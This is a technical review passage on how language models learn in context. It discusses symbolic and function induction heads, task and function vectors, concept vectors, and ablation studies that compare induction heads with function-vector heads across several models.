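Some tasks depend on the relations between words rather than their meanings. After "cat pen cat, oak sun oak, cup fig", the next word should be "cup", because the third word of each group repeats the first (an ABA rule). Under an ABB rule, the third word repeats the second.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3-70B on both rules with randomly chosen tokens. Given two complete groups, the model finished the third correctly 95% of the time. The researchers propose that three kinds of head work in sequence:

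1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of a group to its earlier copy. They pass on that copy's position in the group, such as "first", and mostly leave out the word itself.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third words of the complete groups. They copy the role found there.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look for the word with that role in the unfinished group and copy it, which gives "cup".

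The patching test for the first two kinds uses pairs of prompts that follow different rules but have the same correct answer. For example, the correct answer is "cup" for both the prompt above and "pen cat cat, sun oak oak, fig cup", which follows the ABB rule. If a head carries the answer as a word, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role "second", the model should now answer "fig", which is wrong for both original prompts. Yang and colleagues found a fairly small set of heads that pushed the model toward this wrong answer.

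Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. As a control, the researchers ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads to get the same result. They ran the patching and ablation tests on a single model, with only 20 prompts each. The roles weren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head retained some information about the particular tokens.

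A follow-up paper, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), reports on models trained from scratch on a similar task. When the task had a small vocabulary and few rules, the models first relied on simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training. The transformers that learned Markov chains also began with a simpler statistical solution.

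Retrieval heads can only return a word from the prompt. The mechanism could finish "cup fig" with "cup", but it couldn't produce "slow".

### Copying a function

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied whether models can follow a pattern when the correct answer never appears among the examples. After "1+1=3, 2+2=5", a model that has picked up the pattern should complete "3+3=" with 7. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were almost perfect with eight examples.

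Ye and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. This form of activation patching sends the changed activation only to a chosen later component. They compared off-by-one prompts with ordinary addition in Gemma-2 (9B), using single-digit numbers. Previous-token heads attend from the 3 in "1+1=3" to the "=" before it, where the model has presumably already predicted 2. The researchers propose that these heads record the discrepancy at the 3. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and add the +1 operation to the residual stream. A third group of heads, in the last two layers, appears to combine the results.

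With 16 examples, Gemma-2 solved 86% of the off-by-one addition problems. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that the six heads are necessary, although the researchers had searched for the circuit using prompts with only four examples, where accuracy was 33%.

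Another experiment tested whether the heads carry an operation or a particular number. After "2=2, 3=", a model would normally predict 3. Adding the outputs of the function induction heads shifted the prediction toward 4, and the same method worked for other digits. Each head contributed only part of the operation. For an input of 3, one head promoted 4, another promoted every digit above 3, a third suppressed 3, and a fourth suppressed 2. Nine heads, including three that the original search had rated as weak, together produced the effect of adding one.

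Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, though the third group was less distinct in Mistral. They also report that models reuse the mechanism for base-8 addition, for the Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet) and for multiple-choice questions with shifted answers.

This version comes closest to "fast → slow", because the heads carry an operation that the model applies to a new input. Here too, the match could simply be to earlier "=" signs.

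### Does "induction" still predict anything?

Every attention head compares a query with keys and passes on values. If researchers may decide afterwards what counts as the match and what counts as the copy, they can describe almost any head that attends to the examples as an induction head, and the term would distinguish very little. It was already loose in 2021. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it then covered a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to appear together.

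This objection is right about the general idea of matching and copying, but each specific version makes claims that an experiment could contradict:

| Version | Match | Copy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | the last one or more tokens | a mixture of the tokens that followed | predictions change when the order changes but the relevant counts don't |
| Meaning | the same preceding token, or the same place in a list | the meaning of a word | patching the heads also transfers the language or spelling |
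| Role | the same place in a pattern | a role such as "first" | patching the heads transfers a particular word |
| Function | the point where an answer begins | an operation such as +1 | the heads promote an old answer when the input changes |

Some of these predictions have partly failed. Yang and colleagues found traces of individual tokens in the heads they studied, which is evidence against purely abstract roles. The Pythia results are evidence against a general separation between tokens and meanings.

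The versions also appear to be separate mechanisms. In Llama-3-70B, a head's score for symbolic induction correlated only weakly (0.13) with its score for literal induction on random tokens. In the four models that Feucht and colleagues studied, scores for copying concepts and copying tokens were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The random-token score behind much of the 2022 case for induction heads is therefore a poor way to find the more abstract kinds. The kinds may still be linked developmentally, since some of OLMo-2's best concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, but this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

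The abstract versions also differ in how they relate to function vectors, compact representations of a task that a few heads build. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a head's score for symbolic induction and its score for producing function vectors, and concluded that these are essentially the same heads. In Llama-2 (7B), by contrast, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between function induction heads (layers 29 to 31) and function-vector heads (all before layer 20). They suggest that both may do the same kind of work, with the later heads becoming active only when a task needs an extra final step.

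## Task vectors and function vectors

The prompt "fast →" doesn't specify that the model should give the opposite. Two research groups reported in 2023 that inserting a single vector into such a prompt, without any examples, made the model give opposites. One group used the whole residual stream at the last arrow of a prompt with examples, and the other summed the outputs of a few attention heads.

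### Taking the whole state at the arrow

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples S into a vector A(S), and the later layers apply it to the query x without using the examples again:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the full model and f stands for the later layers. In a normal run the stages can overlap, because the arrow can attend to the query in early layers and to the examples in late ones. Hendel and colleagues separated them as follows:

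1. Give the model the antonym examples and a dummy query, such as "old →", and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
2. Give the model only "fast →".
3. Replace the residual stream at this arrow after layer L with the task vector, and run the remaining layers.

The dummy query keeps the answer "slow" out of the vector. The replacement also erases any information about "fast" already stored at the arrow, so later layers have to retrieve the word again through attention.

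The researchers tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The best layer was an intermediate one in every model. On average the task vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples, while the same prompts without a vector reached only 10 to 20%. The antonym results for four of the models were:

| Model | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
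|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33% | 74% | 70% |
| LLaMA 13B | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| LLaMA 30B | 37% | 76% | 82% |
| Pythia 12B | 34% | 72% | 74% |

Converting letters to uppercase shows the vector's effect more clearly than antonyms do, since the models often completed "fast →" with an opposite even without examples. LLaMA 13B never converted letters to uppercase without examples, but did so 94% of the time with the vector. Some tasks transferred poorly. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation reached 26% accuracy, compared with 76% with examples.

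### Summing the outputs of a few heads

The residual stream at the arrow contains much besides the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first used a similar method and averaged the stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time on prompts without examples. They then looked for a stronger vector among the attention heads, because only attention can bring information from the examples to the last token.

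For antonyms, their method works like this:

1. Run the model on 100 intact prompts, each with ten antonym pairs and a query. Average the output of every head at the last token. For head j in layer ℓ, write this average as ā_ℓj.
2. Take other antonym prompts and shuffle the answers among the pairs.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, but replace one head's output with ā_ℓj. The gain in the probability of the correct answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

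   CIE_ℓj(p̃) = P(y | p̃, a_ℓj := ā_ℓj) − P(y | p̃)

4. Do the same for every head, on 25 shuffled prompts from each of 18 tasks, always using averages from the matching task. The mean is the head's average indirect effect:

   AIE_ℓj = (1/|𝒯|) Σ_t (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_p̃ CIE_ℓj(p̃)

   where 𝒯 is the set of tasks and P̃_t is the set of shuffled prompts for task t.
5. Select the set 𝒜 of heads with the highest AIE, and add up their average outputs on intact antonym prompts. This sum is the function vector (FV):

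   v_antonym = Σ_(ℓ,j)∈𝒜 ā_ℓj

If patching a head raises the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, its CIE on that prompt is 0.06. The AIE averages over all tasks, so the FV heads are the same for antonyms and translation, and only their outputs differ. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads, because adding more helped little on most tasks. They used 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The strongest heads were in the early and middle layers, and at the last token they attended mostly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads would also attend to the answers on such prompts, but some of the FV heads did not behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

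To inject the FV, the researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v_antonym

They did this about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J. Because they add the vector instead of replacing the stream, whatever the model has computed about "fast" stays in place. Averaged over six tasks, antonyms among them, the accuracies were:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with FV | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with FV |
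|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact examples, so 100% in this table means matching the model's few-shot performance, not a perfect score on the task. On antonyms alone, the FV reached 48.2% in GPT-J without examples. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the FV and 55.2% of the time with it.

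The accuracies in both papers are now mostly of historical interest, since they come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Researchers still use the methods, including on newer models.

### More than a shift between words

Todd and colleagues point out that antonyms rule out a simpler explanation, in which the FV is an offset between word embeddings, like the roughly constant difference between the vectors for countries and their capitals. If adding an offset v turned "fast" into "slow" and "slow" into "fast", then 2v would be zero, and the two words would have the same embedding.

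The FV might instead just raise the probability of suitable answers. When the researchers converted the antonym FV into token scores, the top tokens included "lesser", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but aren't a list of likely answers. A vector built to reproduce the scores of the FV's top 100 tokens reached only 4.8% on antonyms. A vector that matched the scores of all roughly 50,000 tokens reached 39.6%, but matching that many scores nearly determines all 4,096 entries of the FV itself, so this result is weak evidence about whether token scores explain the effect.

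The depth at which injection works is better evidence. If a function vector acted directly on the output, injecting it in the last layers would work too, but its effect there fell almost to zero. The layers after the injection must therefore do much of the computation that finds the opposite.

### The same concept in another format

If an FV stands for "antonym" in general, prompts with word pairs and prompts with multiple-choice questions should yield similar vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) with seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of concept and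 format had 50 prompts, or 1,050 in all.

The function vectors (FVs) for one concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, FVs from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so the type of question shaped the vector more than the concept did. The outputs of the three attention heads that ranked among the top ten in every format were also nearly orthogonal across question types.

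They then searched for heads with more stable outputs. For each head, they made a table of the cosine similarities between its outputs on every pair of prompts, and a second table with a 1 wherever two prompts shared a concept and a 0 elsewhere. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables, so it is high when the head's outputs are similar on antonym prompts in all formats and different on prompts for other concepts. The concept vector is the sum of the best heads' outputs. Even these vectors kept some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

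Concept vectors and FVs come mostly from different heads in similar layers. This table gives the number of heads that appear in both rankings:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is clear for the strongest heads but not further down the lists. The two lists of 100 heads share 28, while two random sets of 100 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share about ten.

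To compare the vectors as steering tools, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French pairs, then a query such as "salty →". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word for "salty", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The largest gains, in percentage points, were:

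| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and an opening bracket came before every answer letter in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors therefore encoded the language and layout of their source prompts along with the concept.

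The table covers one query in one model, but the wider results had the same pattern. FVs usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. In a test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples promoted the Spanish antonym. However, concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a concept already in the prompt but not introduce one.

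Some FV heads still matter when the format changes, despite the near-orthogonality. Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from one format into shuffled prompts in another. In the 70B Llama, the five most effective heads always included one to four of the original top five FV heads and never included a top-five concept head. The best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 when its output was patched from multiple-choice prompts into English open-ended ones, but by only 0.02 in the opposite direction.

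Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, gives another reason not to rely too heavily on cosine similarity, because two vectors can point in different directions and still have much the same effect. He made each steering vector by subtracting the average residual stream without examples from the average with them. The study covered 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for antonyms, plurals and past tense lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy when applied to a different wording. Across the models, after accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer. All the wordings were open-ended, so this doesn't contradict the multiple-choice results.

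### Mappings that one vector can't carry

A single vector has to hold everything the later layers need to know about the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that it works like one artificial example, a weighted blend of the examples in the prompt. They derived this for a simplified transformer without softmax, trained to estimate a matrix W from pairs with y = Wx. If the blended example has input x_tv and output y_tv, a single attention layer predicts, up to a constant factor,

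ŷ = y_tv (x_tv · x)

Every prediction is then a scalar multiple of y_tv, and the query x determines only the scalar. The estimate of W therefore has rank one.

Such a mapping can't in general turn x into y and also y back into x. Both outputs would lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the mapping twice gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1, and the mapping can only copy the input or reverse its sign.

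Dong and colleagues looked for the same limit in LLaMA 7B, using ten examples. They combined tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". The ordinary antonym and copying tasks already run in both directions.

| Task | Vector, one direction | Examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 91% | 100% | 55% |
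| Singular to plural | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying | – | 100% | 98% |

The letter task gives the clearest result because the model made no mistakes with examples. With the vector, it usually found the right letter but got upper or lower case wrong about half the time. The French result is harder to interpret because the model did poorly even with examples.

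These failures are better established than the explanation for them. On its own, a rank-one mapping could turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" only if the embeddings of "A" and "B" lay on one line, but the vector did this 91% of the time. The model's later layers must therefore supply the individual letter pairs. The success with antonyms fits the theory only if the embeddings of opposites are each other's negatives, which is an idealisation. The same errors could also arise if the state at the arrow already favours the letter case that the dummy query called for.

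Using several vectors helped a little. Dong and colleagues put a separate vector at every arrow of a prompt with four examples. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 72.5% with these vectors, 70.4% with one vector and 67.2% with none.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, identify a different limit. For any head, on any prompt,

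u = w u′ + b

where u is the head's output, b is the part that comes from the examples, and w is the share of attention that goes to all other tokens. The vector u′ is the output the head would have if it could attend only to those other tokens. If 70% of the attention goes to the examples, w is 0.3, and the contribution from the query shrinks to 30% of what it would otherwise be. A fixed vector can stand in for b, but it can't do this scaling, because the change depends on u′ and therefore on the query.

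Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of prompts and applied both to new prompts without examples. In four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this performed better overall than task vectors and FVs on eight tasks, including multi-step maths problems. Fixed vectors had already recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple word tasks. The identity only splits a weighted average, so it holds for any text and doesn't explain what the examples contribute. The evidence for that comes from the averaged values, which still work on new queries.

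Negation may be another hard case. In the sentence "I do not call customer service often", "not" is the negation cue, and its scope is the part of the sentence it negates. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted task vectors and function vectors for finding cues and scopes from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. They tested only sentences the models had handled correctly with ten examples. For cues, the vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For scope, they reached between 0 and 50%, depending on the output format.

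Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may struggle to produce answers of several words, or may have a weak grasp of scope to begin with. Answer length can't be the only reason, because the models also did poorly in a format that required only the last word of the scope. Even with examples, GPT-J scored 24.5% and Qwen3-4B 32.6% in that format, well below the 56.9% of a simple baseline. In this case the vector may fail because the models had not reliably learned the task from the examples.

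### What successful steering proves

Successful steering shows that a vector is sufficient only in that model, at that layer and strength, and with that kind of prompt. The vector selects an ability the model already has, so a vector for the opposites task works only if the later layers can already find opposites. In the six models Nadaf tested, steering generally worked best on tasks that the model already did better without examples or steering, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87.

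Hendel and colleagues tested whether the model normally relies on such a vector by leaving examples of one task in the prompt and injecting the vector of another. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, LLaMA 7B gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples of the next letter of the alphabet and an uppercase vector, it gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples but mostly followed the vector. This supports the two-stage account, although the replacement also removed everything the examples had already contributed at the arrow. Ablations such as Yin and Steinhardt's test more directly whether a model needs its FV heads.

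A vector that induces a behaviour may be one of many that do. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour. Successful steering also doesn't show how the model forms the vector. Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model forms a task vector or how it uses one. Todd and colleagues identify heads that carry the task information, but do not explain how those heads combine "hot → cold" and "big → small" into one instruction.

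Testing whether a vector is abstract means testing it across formats. Concept vectors do better on this test than FVs, although FVs are more effective at starting a task. Opiełka and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which their experiments don't distinguish. The concept heads might recognise the task while the FV heads carry it out, or the concept heads might belong to a backup circuit that has little influence in normal use.

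## Whether induction heads or function-vector heads carry few-shot learning

A function vector can make a model perform a task without examples, but the model may not need its FV heads when the prompt includes examples, because it could rely on induction heads instead. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", both kinds of head attend from the last arrow to "cold" and "small", so either could pass information from the examples to the answer. Researchers have tried to find out which kind few-shot learning depends on by removing one and measuring few-shot accuracy.

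### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by induction score and mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3% (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama). As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

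General knowledge doesn't help with the main tasks. In one, the model labels four letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In another, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. A harder version has four labels.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout. They kept the heads but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, the final colon could no longer attend to the earlier labels, because each label had followed a colon. If the heads matter because of their induction pattern, blocking that pattern should do about as much damage as removing the heads.

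The table gives accuracy in percent, first for 1% of the heads and then for 3%. The models saw 20 examples in the four-label task and 10 in the others.

| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 / 51.5 | 65.3 / 58.7 | 85.9 / 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 / 69.4 | 97.3 / 82.2 | 99.3 / 98.3 |
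| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 / 40.8 | 59.8 / 45.2 | 76.5 / 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 / 72.5 | 72.1 / 61.2 | 86.9 / 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 / 89.1 | 88.2 / 83.3 | 94.6 / 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 / 41.3 | 65.4 / 37.4 | 76.8 / 73.1 |

Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so Llama could barely do the letter task without the top 3% of its induction heads. Blocking the induction pattern did somewhat less damage than ablating the heads in Llama, and more in InternLM2. The larger effect in InternLM2 may be because a blocked head still produces an output from the other tokens it attends to, while an ablated head contributes only its average output.

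The word pairs also show that induction heads can match related words, not just identical ones. In the two-label version, the researchers excluded examples that shared a word with the query in the same role, so "mango monkey" never appeared before "mango shark". In one of Llama's strongest induction heads, the last token of "grape" attended to words that had followed earlier fruits.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. In Llama, removing 1% of the induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% when the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the examples now lowered the model's accuracy. For hate-speech detection, however, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing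 random ones.

Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, though they acknowledged there may be others. Attention knockout doesn't show which kind of head is responsible. If some of the chosen heads also carried function vectors, preventing them from attending to the labels would have disrupted both functions.

### Removing one kind while keeping the other

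Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They treated the top 2% of heads by each score as the induction heads and the FV heads. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

The two scores are nevertheless correlated. In most of the models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that range is roughly 102nd to 51st place. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore also remove many FV heads, even if the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap.

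Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads "with exclusion", so that removing one kind of head would not also remove the top heads of the other kind. To remove n induction heads, they removed the n heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any head in the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score. To remove n FV heads, they did the reverse. For example, if the induction ranking begins A, B, C, D, E, and B and D are FV heads, removing three induction heads means removing A, C and E.

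They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads. To avoid choosing and testing FV heads on the same tasks, they computed FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. When they did not exclude heads that appeared on both lists, removing induction heads or FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing FV heads hurt it more than removing induction heads. The two effects converged as they removed more heads, as one would expect if the lists increasingly overlapped.

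With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect, and the gap widened with model size. The findings also held when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

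FV scores showed no clear trend with model size, so they don't explain the widening gap. The scores were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this may be because these two models have unusually wide heads.

The comparison favours FV heads in one respect, because they were chosen for their effect on few-shot prompts, whereas induction heads were chosen for their attention on random tokens. FV heads have this advantage even when the accuracy test uses new tasks. But it can't explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random heads.

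### Why token-loss difference gives another answer

On ordinary text, by contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. The 2022 argument for induction heads relied on this measure, which accounts for much of its apparent conflict with the few-shot results.

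Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models of the 3-billion-parameter class, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a standard 36-layer transformer, the second was grown from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of layers, and the third was a "looped" model that runs one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more.

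They then removed 9% of the heads and measured the rise in loss at every position in the text. Removing FV heads raised the loss early on, and the increase then mostly levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position. If the loss rises by the same amount at every position, the difference between early and late losses doesn't change. For example, if the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens rise from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.5 and 3.1 (invented figures), the difference is still 0.4. FV heads can therefore matter a great deal for ordinary text without affecting this measure. In the standard model, they remained more important than induction heads even late in the text.

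In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting late tokens. When the researchers removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads also hurt few-shot performance more in these two models than in the standard one. The balance between the two kinds of head therefore depends on how a model gets its depth as well as its size. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

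### Induction heads that become FV heads

The two kinds of head are also linked during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of heads that stayed induction heads. The induction scores of these eventual FV heads then declined while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no FV heads that turned into induction heads.

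Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads: the model learns the simpler mechanism first, which helps it find a better one that then replaces it. This fits the order of events and the one-way change from induction heads to FV heads, but it doesn't explain why some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training. Their second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall because their attention now serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt point out that this fits poorly with their ablations, in which FV heads without notable induction scores were still important.

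Part of the correlation may arise because the induction score measures only where a head attends, while the FV score depends on what the head passes on. A head that attends to the token after each earlier arrow could pass on "cold" and "small", or it could pass on that each is the opposite of the word before the arrow. Such a head might first learn where to attend and later change what it passes on. This is speculative too, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the falling induction scores mean that the attention also changes.

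Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads did. Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement or that FV heads need them to form. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training, which could test both claims.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to that experiment by changing which tokens a model is trained to predict. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. For one model, called Hapax, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text. For example, once "leys" has followed "urs", the next "leys" after "urs" is excluded. Hapax still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data, but wasn't trained to predict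 them.

This actively discourages copying. Whenever Hapax is trained to predict the token that follows a repeated token, the correct answer is one that did not follow it earlier, so literal induction is always wrong at these positions.

Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest scores, six made the correct token less likely. Having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers instead dropped the same number of tokens at random, copying accuracy after 5,000 steps was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

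Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning with five examples per prompt. Their 34 "abstractive" tasks require the model to produce an answer instead of picking one out of the input.

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
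| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Antonyms | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Picking the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |

The last task is "extractive", meaning its answer appears in the input. Hapax did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. So suppressing literal copying hurt performance on tasks that need copying but barely changed the average on the others.

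Hapax's lead in the second row partly reflects the test's design. Sentiment classification has only two labels, so excluding the correct one from the examples means all five have the wrong one. The ordinary model scored 2.7% on this task and Hapax 36.8%, but a model could do well just by avoiding earlier answers. Past tense and capitals are better evidence, since the ordinary model's accuracy on them was almost the same with or without this restriction. Both models were limited, as their antonym scores show. In a larger pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on the 34 tasks was 23.0% for the ordinary model and 25.2% for Hapax, but Hapax still solved only 7.9% of the antonyms.

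FV heads and the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had described also formed in Hapax, and both mattered more for the abstractive tasks than the heads with the highest induction scores. When correct answers were kept out of the examples, the two models also began to improve at about the same time. This is strong evidence that FV heads don't require the usual sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. As Hapax trained, its token-loss difference got worse, but its abstractive ability grew.

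The results don't rule out a weaker form of the first conjecture, in which induction helps FV heads develop but isn't essential. Hapax kept some heads with the induction attention pattern, and its loss left out only exact repeats, so fuzzy induction could still lower the loss. A stricter version also left out near matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the tokens, and average accuracy fell to 10.9%. The researchers caution that the drop could come from losing fuzzy induction or from losing other useful training signal. The main runs also stopped at step 19,900, soon after FV heads emerge in Pythia, so they show little about FV heads late in training.

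### What each side can still claim

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's main tasks, the label is arbitrary and already in the prompt, so a head that matches on category and copies the label can give the answer. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that isn't in the prompt. The case for induction heads is strongest where the model must continue or label a pattern from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on synthetic token sequences, removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three models.

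Even on letter patterns, the effect of removing induction heads can depend on the model and on how many heads are removed. Crosbie and Shutova removed about ten heads from Llama-3-8B and found large losses in performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing the top three induction heads from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B improved performance on the same three kinds of pattern.

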